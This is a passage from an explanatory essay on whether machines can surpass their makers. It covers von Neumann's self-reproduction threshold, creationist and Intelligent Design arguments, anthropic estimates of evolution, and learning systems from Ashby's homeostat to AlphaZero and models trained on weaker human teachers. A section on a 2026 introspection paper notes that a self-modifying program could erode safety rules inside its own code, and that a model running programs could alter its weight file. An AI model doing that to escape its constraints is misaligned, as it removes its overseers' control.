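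McMullin's reading also explains why von Neumann wanted a constructor that can follow any tape. Machines that share A, B and C but have different versions of F form an endless family, ranging from very simple to very complex, and changes to the tape lead from one member to another. Langton's loop, by contrast, makes another loop, and nothing in its design leads to anything more complex.

Such paths exist, but evolution wouldn't necessarily follow them. McMullin notes that the machines are so fragile that natural selection would have little to act on. The grid version needs empty space around it, and von Neumann expected unforeseeable malfunctions wherever it ran into another active machine.

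The small loops also show that von Neumann stated the threshold too simply. He said that a machine below the minimum size can make only machines less complex than itself, but a 12-cell loop makes an exact copy of itself. Exact copying can therefore require a far smaller machine than making something more complex does, at least on a grid whose rules suit the loop.

### How large the threshold is

Von Neumann guessed the threshold was in the millions of parts, if engineers could choose from one or two dozen simple kinds. He admitted he had no good estimate and expected that someone would soon work one out.

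Later examples suggest that no single number marks the threshold. Umberto Pesavento published a working computer version of the grid machine in 1995, with slightly extended rules. It has a few thousand cells, and its tape has more than 100,000. In the programming language Python, 31 characters are enough for a quine, a program that prints its own code. It consists of a piece of text, which corresponds to the tape, and an instruction that prints the text twice, once as code and once as a quotation. A quine can be this short because the language and the computer handle nearly all of the copying. The minimum depends on what the surroundings provide, so "millions" would at best be right for machines built from girders, muscles and signal organs.

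Engineers at the University of Michigan, including Pierre Kabamba and Galip Ulsoy, tried to make the threshold precise. They gave each entity a "generation rank", which reflects its ability to produce offspring that can also reproduce. They proved that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring and never recovers. An entity avoids this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold. From that threshold they derived the minimum information needed to specify such an entity and the minimum length of its description in a given language.

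The theory was applied to a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm from its components. The arm places each component slightly wrong, and a copy counts as a success if every component is within a set tolerance. Without correction, the errors could grow from one generation to the next until the arms could no longer reproduce. When the arm sensed its errors and corrected them, the decline stopped. The calculated thresholds correctly predicted both outcomes.

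This makes the threshold a number that engineers can calculate for a particular system. But the theory helps more with copying than with growth in complexity, because the rank measures the ability to reproduce, and a machine could keep its rank forever without producing anything more complex.

The robot arm also shows that precision can matter as much as size. Von Neumann made a similar point about brains in his 1949 lectures. He multiplied 10 billion neurons by ten signals a second over 60 years and got about 2 × 10^20 signals in a lifetime. If a single failure were fatal, no more than about one signal in 2 × 10^20 could fail. He doubted that neurons were nearly that reliable and concluded that organisms must be able to work around their errors. By contrast, computers of his time stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it.

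### An introspection threshold for language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that self-improving AI also has a threshold. Von Neumann's machine carries a description of its structure and uses it to reproduce. Similarly, they argue, an AI system can keep improving itself without help only if it has a description of how it works and can use it to predict the effects of a change. They call this ability introspection and define it without reference to consciousness.

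The mathematics begins with a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). In effect, a programmer can always write a program that has access to its own code without reading it from anywhere else. If f turns each program into one that prints that program's code, then e is a quine, a program that prints its own code.

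Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure with more steps. The resulting program simulates its own code for a limited time, scores what happened, and outputs a modified version, which then does the same. Without the time limit, the simulation might never end.

They prove that a program of this kind can turn into any other program through a finite series of changes. No part of its code is permanently protected, so a safety rule inside the code could disappear, and only a barrier outside the program could reliably enforce it. But the theorem doesn't show that the program would improve. In the proof, the program accepts every change and works through all possible texts, shortest first, until it reaches the target. For a target of 1,000 bits, this takes more than 10^300 steps.

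Another of their theorems, which comes closer to von Neumann's threshold, concerns systems that can write anything at any place in their own code while leaving the rest unchanged. If such a system is instructed to change nothing, it must output a complete copy of its own code. A finite program can't contain a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, so it has to store a shorter description and expand it, much as A + B + C uses its tape.

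The theorem assumes that the system computes its own changes and that nobody supplies it with its code. A program that reads its own source file from a disk does not meet the second condition. Zhang and colleagues say that such a program depends on outside support and is not autonomous. It could still keep improving itself. Most improvements also don't require the ability to make any change anywhere in the code. A system that could change only nine-tenths of its code might get much better before the remaining tenth limited it.

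The theorem therefore describes what a system needs for complete control over its own code, but improvement may require far less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the claim that sustained self-improvement needs introspection a conjecture. They add that even a system with the right structure might fail to improve if it judged or modified itself badly. They also prove that no procedure can tell, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. Their program avoids this problem by judging only what it observes within the time limit.

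Von Neumann's example of an inheritable mutation was a random change to the tape of a machine that already reproduces, which puts it above his threshold. Zhang and colleagues contradict this when they describe blind mutation as the degenerative process he placed below the threshold. Earlier in their paper, they agree with him that mutation and inheritance can lead to more sophisticated machines. If that is right, complexity can grow in systems that have no model of themselves.

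Their assessment of current language models is based on a review of published experiments, not on the theorems. They sort the experiments by four abilities: modelling oneself, predicting one's own behaviour, finding one's own errors, and using this knowledge to change. They find partial or unreliable forms of each and call the result "quasi-introspection". They conclude that the available evidence doesn't show that any current model has crossed the threshold, which is weaker than saying that none has.

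The evidence is mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another on records of that behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests it had some information about itself that the other lacked. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models often gave worse answers after revising them without outside feedback. Many of the models tested are now old, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

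Zhang and colleagues also suggest structural reasons for the gap. Nobody has shown that deployed models can read and change their own weights, and the weights are far too large to fit in the text a model can process at once. This obstacle depends partly on what people allow, because a model that can run programs could use them to examine or alter a weight file without reading all of it as text. Another proposed obstacle is that a standard model does only a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that writing out intermediate steps partly removes this limit, but say it still doesn't let the model simulate its own weights.

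People don't have complete introspection either, yet they have become much better at making things and at finding ways to make them. This shows that makers can improve for a long time with only partial knowledge of themselves, but it doesn't disprove the conjecture, because people haven't redesigned their brains. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether self-improvement would suddenly become sustainable at some level of introspection or become gradually easier as self-knowledge improved. If the change were gradual, there would be no threshold of the kind von Neumann described.

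## The objection that the argument repeats creationist reasoning

People who reject the complexity ceiling often reply that it repeats an argument for creationism. If complex things can come only from something at least as complex, then people can't have evolved from simpler organisms, and whatever produced the first people must have been at least as complex as they were. This is close to the design argument, which infers an intelligent creator from the complexity of living things.

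The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creationism* mostly uses "creationist" in a narrow sense, for people who take the opening chapters of Genesis as literal history. Supporters of Intelligent Design, a newer movement, accept much of modern biology but hold that complex organisms must be the work of an intelligent agent. The objection concerns how both groups reason about makers, not the age of the earth.

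### The shared premise

The ceiling and the design argument don't need exactly the same premise.

- The ceiling, in its general form, needs the premise that nothing can produce anything more complex than itself.
- The design argument needs the premise that nothing simple and mindless can produce anything as complex as an organism.

Anyone who accepts the ceiling's premise must also accept the design argument's premise, but someone could accept the design argument and reject the ceiling, because the design argument sets no limit on what an intelligent maker can do. Many theologians hold that God is perfectly simple, with no parts. If complexity means the number of parts, such a God would break the ceiling by creating the world. The ceiling therefore rules out more than creationism does, and evolution contradicts both.

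In David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine, so its cause must resemble a human mind. Philo answers that a plan in a mind is also an ordered arrangement, so it needs a cause as much as the material world does. If the cause is another mind with another plan, the series never ends. If the series can stop somewhere, Philo asks, why not stop at the material world? He also doubts that makers must understand what they make. We may admire the carpenter who built a fine ship, and then learn that he only copied a craft that others had improved over ages of trials and mistakes.

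William Paley, who compared organisms to a watch in *Natural Theology* (1802), thought that a watch able to produce other watches would only increase our admiration for the designer of the first one, because the parent watch carries out a plan it did not make. Von Neumann's A + B + C is a machine of this kind, and Paley's point applies to it because the parent doesn't invent F. Paley's watches lack inherited variation and selection, the mechanism Darwin proposed in 1859.

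Atheists have also used the ceiling's premise, that a designer must be at least as complex as its product. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote this about anyone who designs an artefact, and Richard Dawkins wrote much the same about any God who could design DNA. Both used the premise against the design argument. If complexity needs a designer, and the designer is at least as complex as its product, then the designer needs a designer too. Someone who holds the ceiling as a universal law faces the same regress about people. Either the series of ever more complex makers goes back forever, or something very complex had no maker.

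Lloyd Strickland, in *The "who designed the designer?" objection to design arguments*, rejects the regress, and some of his reasons also count against the ceiling. A mind can be complex in the sense of being highly capable without being complex in the sense of having many parts. Spiders build webs by instinct and children at play build without plans, so a designer need not follow a mental blueprint, contrary to Smart's assumption. Even a blueprint can be simpler than its result, as in Strickland's example of rule 30, a cellular automaton that produces chaotic patterns. That example works only for some measures of complexity, because by description length the pattern is barely more complex than the rule and its starting row.

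### MacKenzie's complaint

Robert Beverley MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, objected in 1868 that Darwin's theory implied that to make a perfect and beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how to ...". He thought this absurd and complained that Darwin had given "Absolute Ignorance" the work of "Absolute Wisdom". MacKenzie was defending the first premise of the containment argument, that a maker must completely specify what it makes.

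The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that MacKenzie had described Darwin's theory perfectly and was wrong only to reject it. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called the older view a "trickle-down theory of creation", in which lesser things come from greater ones, and called Darwin's view a "bubble-up theory".

Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, paired MacKenzie's sentence with one about Turing: a perfect computing machine doesn't need to know what arithmetic is. He told Big Think that computers used to be people, typically trained in mathematics, whom employers hired to calculate. Turing showed how to break the work into steps so simple that a machine could follow them without any understanding. Just as evolution can produce a design that no designer understood, a computer can produce a correct sum that none of its parts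 understands.

In a lecture the same year, *Darwin's Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, Dennett argued that people resist evolution and computer models of the mind for the same reason, and he called some participants in debates about consciousness "mind creationists". That may explain why the ceiling appeals to people, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling, because someone could hold a true belief for the reason he describes.

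### Writers who reject both Darwin and superintelligence

The connection is also historical. The Discovery Institute in Seattle, the main organisation behind Intelligent Design, runs a centre for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, which publishes Mind Matters News. The centre's director, the engineer Robert Marks, argued in *Non-Computable You* (2022) that no machine will ever have creativity, understanding or sentience, because they cannot be computed.

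In 2019 Eric Holloway, an associate fellow of the centre, argued in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* that AI could not improve itself without limit. He cited the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing a data set can't add information about the thing it describes. He reasoned that AI systems therefore need more data to keep improving, and that processor speed limits how much data they can use. Since transistors could not keep shrinking for much longer, he expected progress to slow or stop.

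Under the inequality, a machine can keep improving as long as new data arrive, so the argument's conclusion depends mostly on a forecast about chips. Holloway quoted a 2016 report that Intel expected silicon transistors to shrink for only another five years, and AI systems have improved a great deal since those five years ended. His better point is that steady improvement doesn't prove that there is a path to runaway self-improvement, just as someone who drives east from Maryland gets steadily closer to Britain but can't reach it by driving.

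A newer statement comes from William Dembski, the mathematician and philosopher who developed much of the theory behind Intelligent Design. In Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025), an account of a podcast conversation, he describes a child looking for an Easter egg while someone calls out "warmer" or "colder". The hints help only because the person giving them knows something about where the egg is. Dembski infers that evolution, too, needs information from an intelligent source. He also calls human-level machine intelligence a myth, but for a different reason, which is that people learn to drive from far less experience than the billions of video frames Tesla uses. This is evidence that current machines learn inefficiently, but it doesn't show that they always will.

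Design theorists also don't apply their limit to people. According to *The Law of Conservation of Information*, an article in Salvo, a magazine sympathetic to the movement, Dembski considers the ability to create information the defining property of intelligence. If so, people can add new information, and conservation of information gives no reason to think they can't build something more complex than themselves. It would only stop machines from doing so. The argument therefore applies to the runaway claim, and it relies on a definition under which only minds can create information.

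### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, tried to measure the help that a search receives. Let p be the probability that a blind search finds its target, and q the probability that an assisted search does. The active information is

I₊ = −log₂(p/q) = log₂(q/p).

In their example, someone has eight tries to open a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so p is 8 in 100,000. If the person knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and q is 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times p, so the active information is 5 bits. A false tip can make q smaller than p, which makes the active information negative.

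They also applied the measure to Weasel, a program that Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character could be any of 26 letters or a space, so a single random guess succeeds with probability 1/27²⁸, or about one in 10⁴⁰. Each character takes log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75, so the whole line takes about 133 bits.

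Weasel starts with a random string, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the target, and repeats. One version needs about 728 tries, according to The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), a post on a blog that criticises Intelligent Design. The active information is then about 124 bits. The remaining 9 or so bits are log₂ 728, which accounts for the better odds a blind search would have with 728 guesses instead of one.

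The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a line from *Julius Caesar* to explain why a process that keeps partial successes is fast. A monkey has no realistic chance of typing the whole line correctly in one go, but the task becomes manageable if it can keep each correct letter and retype only the others. A 28-character line would then take about 100 rounds on average.

Dembski and Marks are right that the programmer supplied the help in this case, because Weasel contains the target and compares every string with it. Dawkins himself warned that this feature was misleading, since evolution has no distant goal. He meant the program only to show how much faster selection is when it builds on earlier successes.

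However, a test doesn't have to contain the answer. Dembski and Marks's slides *Evolutionary Informatics* show an antenna that NASA found by evolutionary search. The engineers needed a way to score each design, but they didn't have to know what the best design looked like. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a 2025 thread on the Peaceful Science forum, a critic recalls that an opponent insisted a similar program only returned what its programmer had put in, but then failed to find the solution the program had found.

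Active information also increases with the number of guesses. Someone who makes 1,024 random guesses instead of one gains about 10 bits, despite knowing nothing more about the target. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone had knowledge of the target to put in.

The Panda's Thumb interprets conservation of information in a way that is compatible with evolution. On this reading, the information is in how fitness changes from one genotype to the next, and selection transfers it into the genes. For example, a polar bear's genome has come to reflect facts about cold and ice. This information comes from the bear's surroundings, and no mind has to supply it unless a mind must have arranged those surroundings.

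### No Free Lunch

Dembski and Marks do think the surroundings need an explanation. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they ask how hard it is to find a good search method. Suppose the success rates of all possible methods average p, the rate of blind search. If a fraction s of the methods succeed with probability q or better, those methods alone contribute at least s·q to the average, so s can't exceed p/q. In the Weasel case, the chance of randomly picking a method as good as the one used is at most about one in 2¹²⁴. On this accounting, finding a good method adds at least as much difficulty as the method removes from the original search.

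The calculation assumes that nature's search methods are drawn at random from all possible ones. Dembski had made a similar assumption in *No Free Lunch* (2002), named after theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems average over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. On that average, all methods that never check the same candidate twice, including blind ones, are equally likely to find a high score within a given number of tries.

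*Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) uses a pack of cards to explain why. If someone shuffles the pack well and spreads it face down, no strategy for turning over cards finds the ace of spades faster than any other. Averaging over all assignments amounts to choosing each score independently at random, so the scores seen so far give no information about the rest.

Dembski applied the theorem to genomes and concluded that if fitness is distributed over them in this random way, evolution can do no better than blind search, which would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. If fitness isn't distributed randomly, he concluded, an intelligent designer must have arranged the distribution.

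Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, rejects both halves. Fitness is not random in this way, because similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Under Dembski's assumption, changing a single letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters, and the human mutation rate is high enough that we would all be dead. The pattern also doesn't need a designer, since similar causes often have similar effects throughout nature. For example, much of our DNA doesn't code for anything, so most small changes to it make no detectable difference.

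He adds that such clustering doesn't guarantee that evolution can reach the highest peaks. To find out whether it can, one has to study real organisms rather than rely on a theorem about shuffled scores. Guerzhoy's reply to the Ingenia Theorem was similar. In both disputes, a result about arbitrary worlds is of little help in determining what can happen in this one.

### What a resemblance can prove

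An argument isn't wrong just because creationists use a similar one, so these failures don't refute the complexity ceiling. Creationists also didn't originate the idea of conserved information. Salvo's *Immaterial Evidence* credits the biologist Peter Medawar and the computer scientist Tom English, who proposed it before Dembski.

The objection works only when it supplies a counterexample. Evolution, a mindless process, produced people from much simpler organisms, so the premise that nothing can produce anything more complex than itself is false. Descartes's appeal to the total cause would save the premise, but it would no longer limit human makers, because they are only part of the total cause of what they build. Someone who accepts evolution can still believe there is a limit to what humans can build, but needs a reason that applies to humans and not to evolution.

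Some opponents of the singularity in turn accuse its believers of religious thinking. Bringsjord and Bringsjord called belief in the singularity a matter of faith, and Dembski says that human-level AI is becoming an "idol" that people falsely expect to save or replace them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity's best-known advocate, has encouraged the comparison by describing ever faster progress as "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution" in a 2001 talk that Holloway quotes. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared such predictions with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world.

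The likeness is real, at least in Kurzweil's case, but it does not affect whether machines can surpass people. It may be a reason to trust someone's judgement less if they seem to want the prediction to come true. The same caution applies to Mind Matters, which asks its readers for donations in the name of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Kurzweil also claimed that evolution accelerates by its nature, which anyone can check against the history of life, whatever his reasons for believing it.

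### Evolution as an existence proof

The claim that humans cannot build something more complex or intelligent than themselves is easier to defend than the claim that nothing can produce something more complex than itself. Someone can accept the biological account of human origins and still doubt that engineers could match what evolution produced, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, while engineers have a few decades and limited insight.

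Chalmers argued against this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical, non-miraculous process, and if it can do that, he reasoned, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, noting that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

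Evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than people, so its example supports only the conclusion that people could build something as intelligent as themselves. But the human brain has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, so it is very unlikely to be the best mind possible.

The weaker step is inferring what people can do soon from what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that intelligence may have evolved on Earth through extraordinary luck. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone able to ask how hard it is to evolve would still live on a planet where it had, so the fact that it evolved here may not, by itself, tell us whether that was easy or hard. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

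Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 percent would be after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
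- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you look at your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number cancels this out, and you end up with even odds.

The Self-Indication Assumption favours the view that intelligence is not very hard to evolve, because far more people like us would then exist. It does so by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will find this hard to accept. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the mere fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, so one has to look at the details.

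Some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Crows and elephants became intelligent on separate branches too. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors acquired what we needed, so these other cases are evidence that a simple nervous system can develop a long way without extraordinary luck. They don't show how much luck was needed before that ancestor lived, or how large the gap is between a crow's intelligence and a person's.

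The timing of evolution gives more evidence. Call a step hard if its expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in order within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them all within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ.

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the earth formed, and the earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about 21 percent of the planets where it evolved would have completed them as early as ours did, compared with fewer than one in a billion if it took a hundred. The number of hard steps was therefore probably small, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

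The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence does not evolve easily. If it did, it should usually appear much earlier in a planet's life than it did on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives moderate support to the evolutionary argument under the Self-Sampling Assumption and strong support under the Self-Indication Assumption.

None of this supports the general claim that nothing can produce something more complex than itself. Even if people were the result of a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, something simpler would still have produced them. Luck affects only how hard it would be to repeat the result.

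### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also estimate how much computing power it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, and multiply by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would need about 10³⁷ operations per second.

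They put the requirement between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the model is. (Their stated assumptions seem to give 10³⁴ at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, reached 10¹⁶, and they calculated that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸, still far short of the requirement.

This supports the narrower ceiling if the plan is to simulate evolution as it happened and wait for a mind to appear. But natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select directly for intelligence, skip the chemistry of cells, and test each design for far less than a lifetime.

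Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether such shortcuts would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They thought as many as 30 might be necessary, and doubted that the savings would be enough for this plan to succeed. The estimate doesn't apply to engineers who use other methods, just as the resources needed to evolve birds did not determine those needed to build an aeroplane.

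## Made systems that outperform their makers

In 1952 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer by acquiring better strategy than the designer had given it, rather than by out-calculating the designer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already granted that a chess machine might beat the person who programmed it, in an article available online as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Shannon, 1950). Shannon thought the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. A machine that doesn't learn can win only by applying its designer's idea of a good position to more positions than the designer has time to examine.

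His answer was yes, provided the designer lets the machine use information from its own experience. The designer can build in a source of random variation and a test, such as whether a way of playing wins games, and have the machine keep the variants that pass. The machine may then develop a strategy the designer never thought of.

*Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, connects his question with the design argument, which assumes that a machine can't show more design than its designer put in. According to the chapter, Ashby held that the true designer of such a machine is its builder combined with the environment that sends it information. This combination is close to Descartes's total cause.

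### Amplifying selection

Four years later, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he tried to show that people of average intelligence could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human. He regarded solving a problem as selecting the answer from all the possibilities, which are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and specifying it takes about 73 bits if each symbol could be any of 50. Ashby calculated that the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce those bits, in a suitable code, more than 100,000 times a second. A child who doodles for long enough will also write the equation, along with endless false ones that it stops writing as it learns mathematics.

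Ashby rejected the claim that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He replied that a medieval engineer could have argued in the same way that no machine delivers more work than its operator puts in. But a stoker can keep a whole factory running by spending a little energy to shovel coal into a furnace, because the burning coal supplies the rest. Selection can also work in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

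Ashby measured this amplification in bits. Suppose someone knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, which is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The amplification doesn't create information from nothing, because the secretary needs a directory that other people compiled, just as the stoker needs coal. A selecting machine also needs either outside information or computing time.

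Ashby had already built a small machine, the homeostat, that worked this way. It had four boxes, each with a needle, that acted on one another through electrical feedback. If the needles weren't stable at their central positions, the machine changed its own settings until they were, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers. Ashby chose this condition and supplied the combinations, but he didn't foresee which ones would work.

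Trying whole combinations at random is hopeless for large problems, but a machine that can test each component separately and keep the correct ones is fast. With 1,000 components and 100 possibilities for each, it needs at most 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems fall between these two extremes. Ashby thought they were often closer to the easy one, because small changes in nature usually have small effects. He considered chess a misleading test because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

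He hoped that machines would eventually find economic policies to meet targets such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. His argument shows that a designer's ability to select doesn't limit the machine's, but not that every problem has a test a machine can use. Much of the later evidence depends on whether such a test exists.

### Learning from play

In eight to ten hours of play, a program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could, as he reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that he called redundant and incomplete. He didn't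 tell it how much each feature mattered, or whether it helped or hurt. The program set the weights itself by comparing its immediate score for a position with the score it got from looking further ahead.

Samuel's checkers program refutes the claim that nothing can surpass its maker, at least for a single skill. But Samuel was not an expert player. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967), he wrote that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters. It was therefore still possible that a program could not surpass the best human players. It was also possible that a program could not surpass what players knew collectively, since the features on Samuel's list came from human ideas about the game.

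AlphaZero also did without the list of features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns starting from random weights and the rules of the game.

1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations, and usually arrives at better moves than the network's first guess.
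3. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game with moves chosen by this search, until the rules determine a win, a loss or a draw.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. In shogi it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and in Go it beat a version of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

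Critics objected that the conditions of AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish, including a fixed time of one minute per move, handicapped Stockfish. A year later, AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match under more usual conditions, by 155 games to 6 with the rest drawn.

Ashby's distinction between outplaying and out-calculating applies to AlphaZero. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero did much more arithmetic on each position and ran on specialised chips, so its total computation was not necessarily smaller. But it won while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions, so it must have been better at judging which ones deserved attention, a skill that nobody programmed into it.

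Stockfish also drew on more than its programmers' skill. Silver and colleagues explain that engines of its kind evaluated positions with features that grandmasters had helped design and programmers had tuned over many years. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often and beat Stockfish from each of them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist had been able to find successful rules of thumb for Go, so nobody could have written down the knowledge of the game that AlphaZero acquired.

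AlphaZero therefore shows that humans can build a system that exceeds their collective skill at these three games, but it leaves open whether there is a ceiling on general intelligence. Silver and colleagues used the same method for all three games but had to train a separate network for each.

### Learning from many weaker teachers

Language models are first trained to imitate people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether such a model can outperform the best person it imitates. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and kept only those between players rated below a certain level. Then they trained networks, which they called ChessFormer, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They did not give the networks the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

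The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, though another passage in the paper puts the first one nearer 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent, so the first network was far better than any of the players it learned from.

Suppose, for example, that a position has one good move and six tempting blunders. Each player finds the good move 40 percent of the time and makes each blunder 10 percent of the time. A network that imitates these players exactly will blunder 60 percent of the time. But the good move is the most common one, so a network that always plays the most common move will never blunder here. This works like a vote among the players, in which their individual mistakes cancel out.

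A setting called temperature controls how the network chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts its teachers would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it rates most likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if all the teachers face the same positions, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't outperform the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. The networks that outperformed their teachers did so only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that it mainly prevents occasional large mistakes.

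Voting fails when the teachers make the same mistake. If 60 percent of players fall into a particular trap, a network at low temperature will fall into it every time. This may be why a third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 by more than random errors. The stronger players' moves also varied less in common positions, which left less for a vote to correct.

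In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can surpass its teachers. They created a web of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each believed some true statements and some false ones. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on what the experts wrote. When each of 100 experts was right about only a fifth of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. Experts who were right about a fact gave the same answer, while the others' errors were scattered over many false ones.

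Besides voting, a model can outperform the people it imitates because people usually write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent in the other's, so each scores 50 percent on a test covering both equally. If each writes 80 percent of the text about their own field, a model that exactly imitates their combined text will be right 74 percent of the time. Abreu and colleagues found that with enough experts, a model could become highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts.

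A model can also combine facts that no single teacher has put together. If one expert knows where a woman was born and another knows who governs that town, neither can say who governs her birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts may be able to. Abreu and colleagues argue that models can do this when combining the facts is simpler for them than memorising every combination.

These experiments show that an imitator can surpass the people it imitates, but not that it can surpass what people know collectively, because the teachers had already supplied every correct move and every fact. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Voting also can't keep producing gains for long, because a network that always plays its top-rated move makes few random errors for a successor that imitates it to cancel.

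### Search against a checker

In mathematics, a proof checker can select which of a model's arguments to keep. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can reject any step that doesn't follow, so a model can propose thousands of faulty arguments without any of them being accepted.

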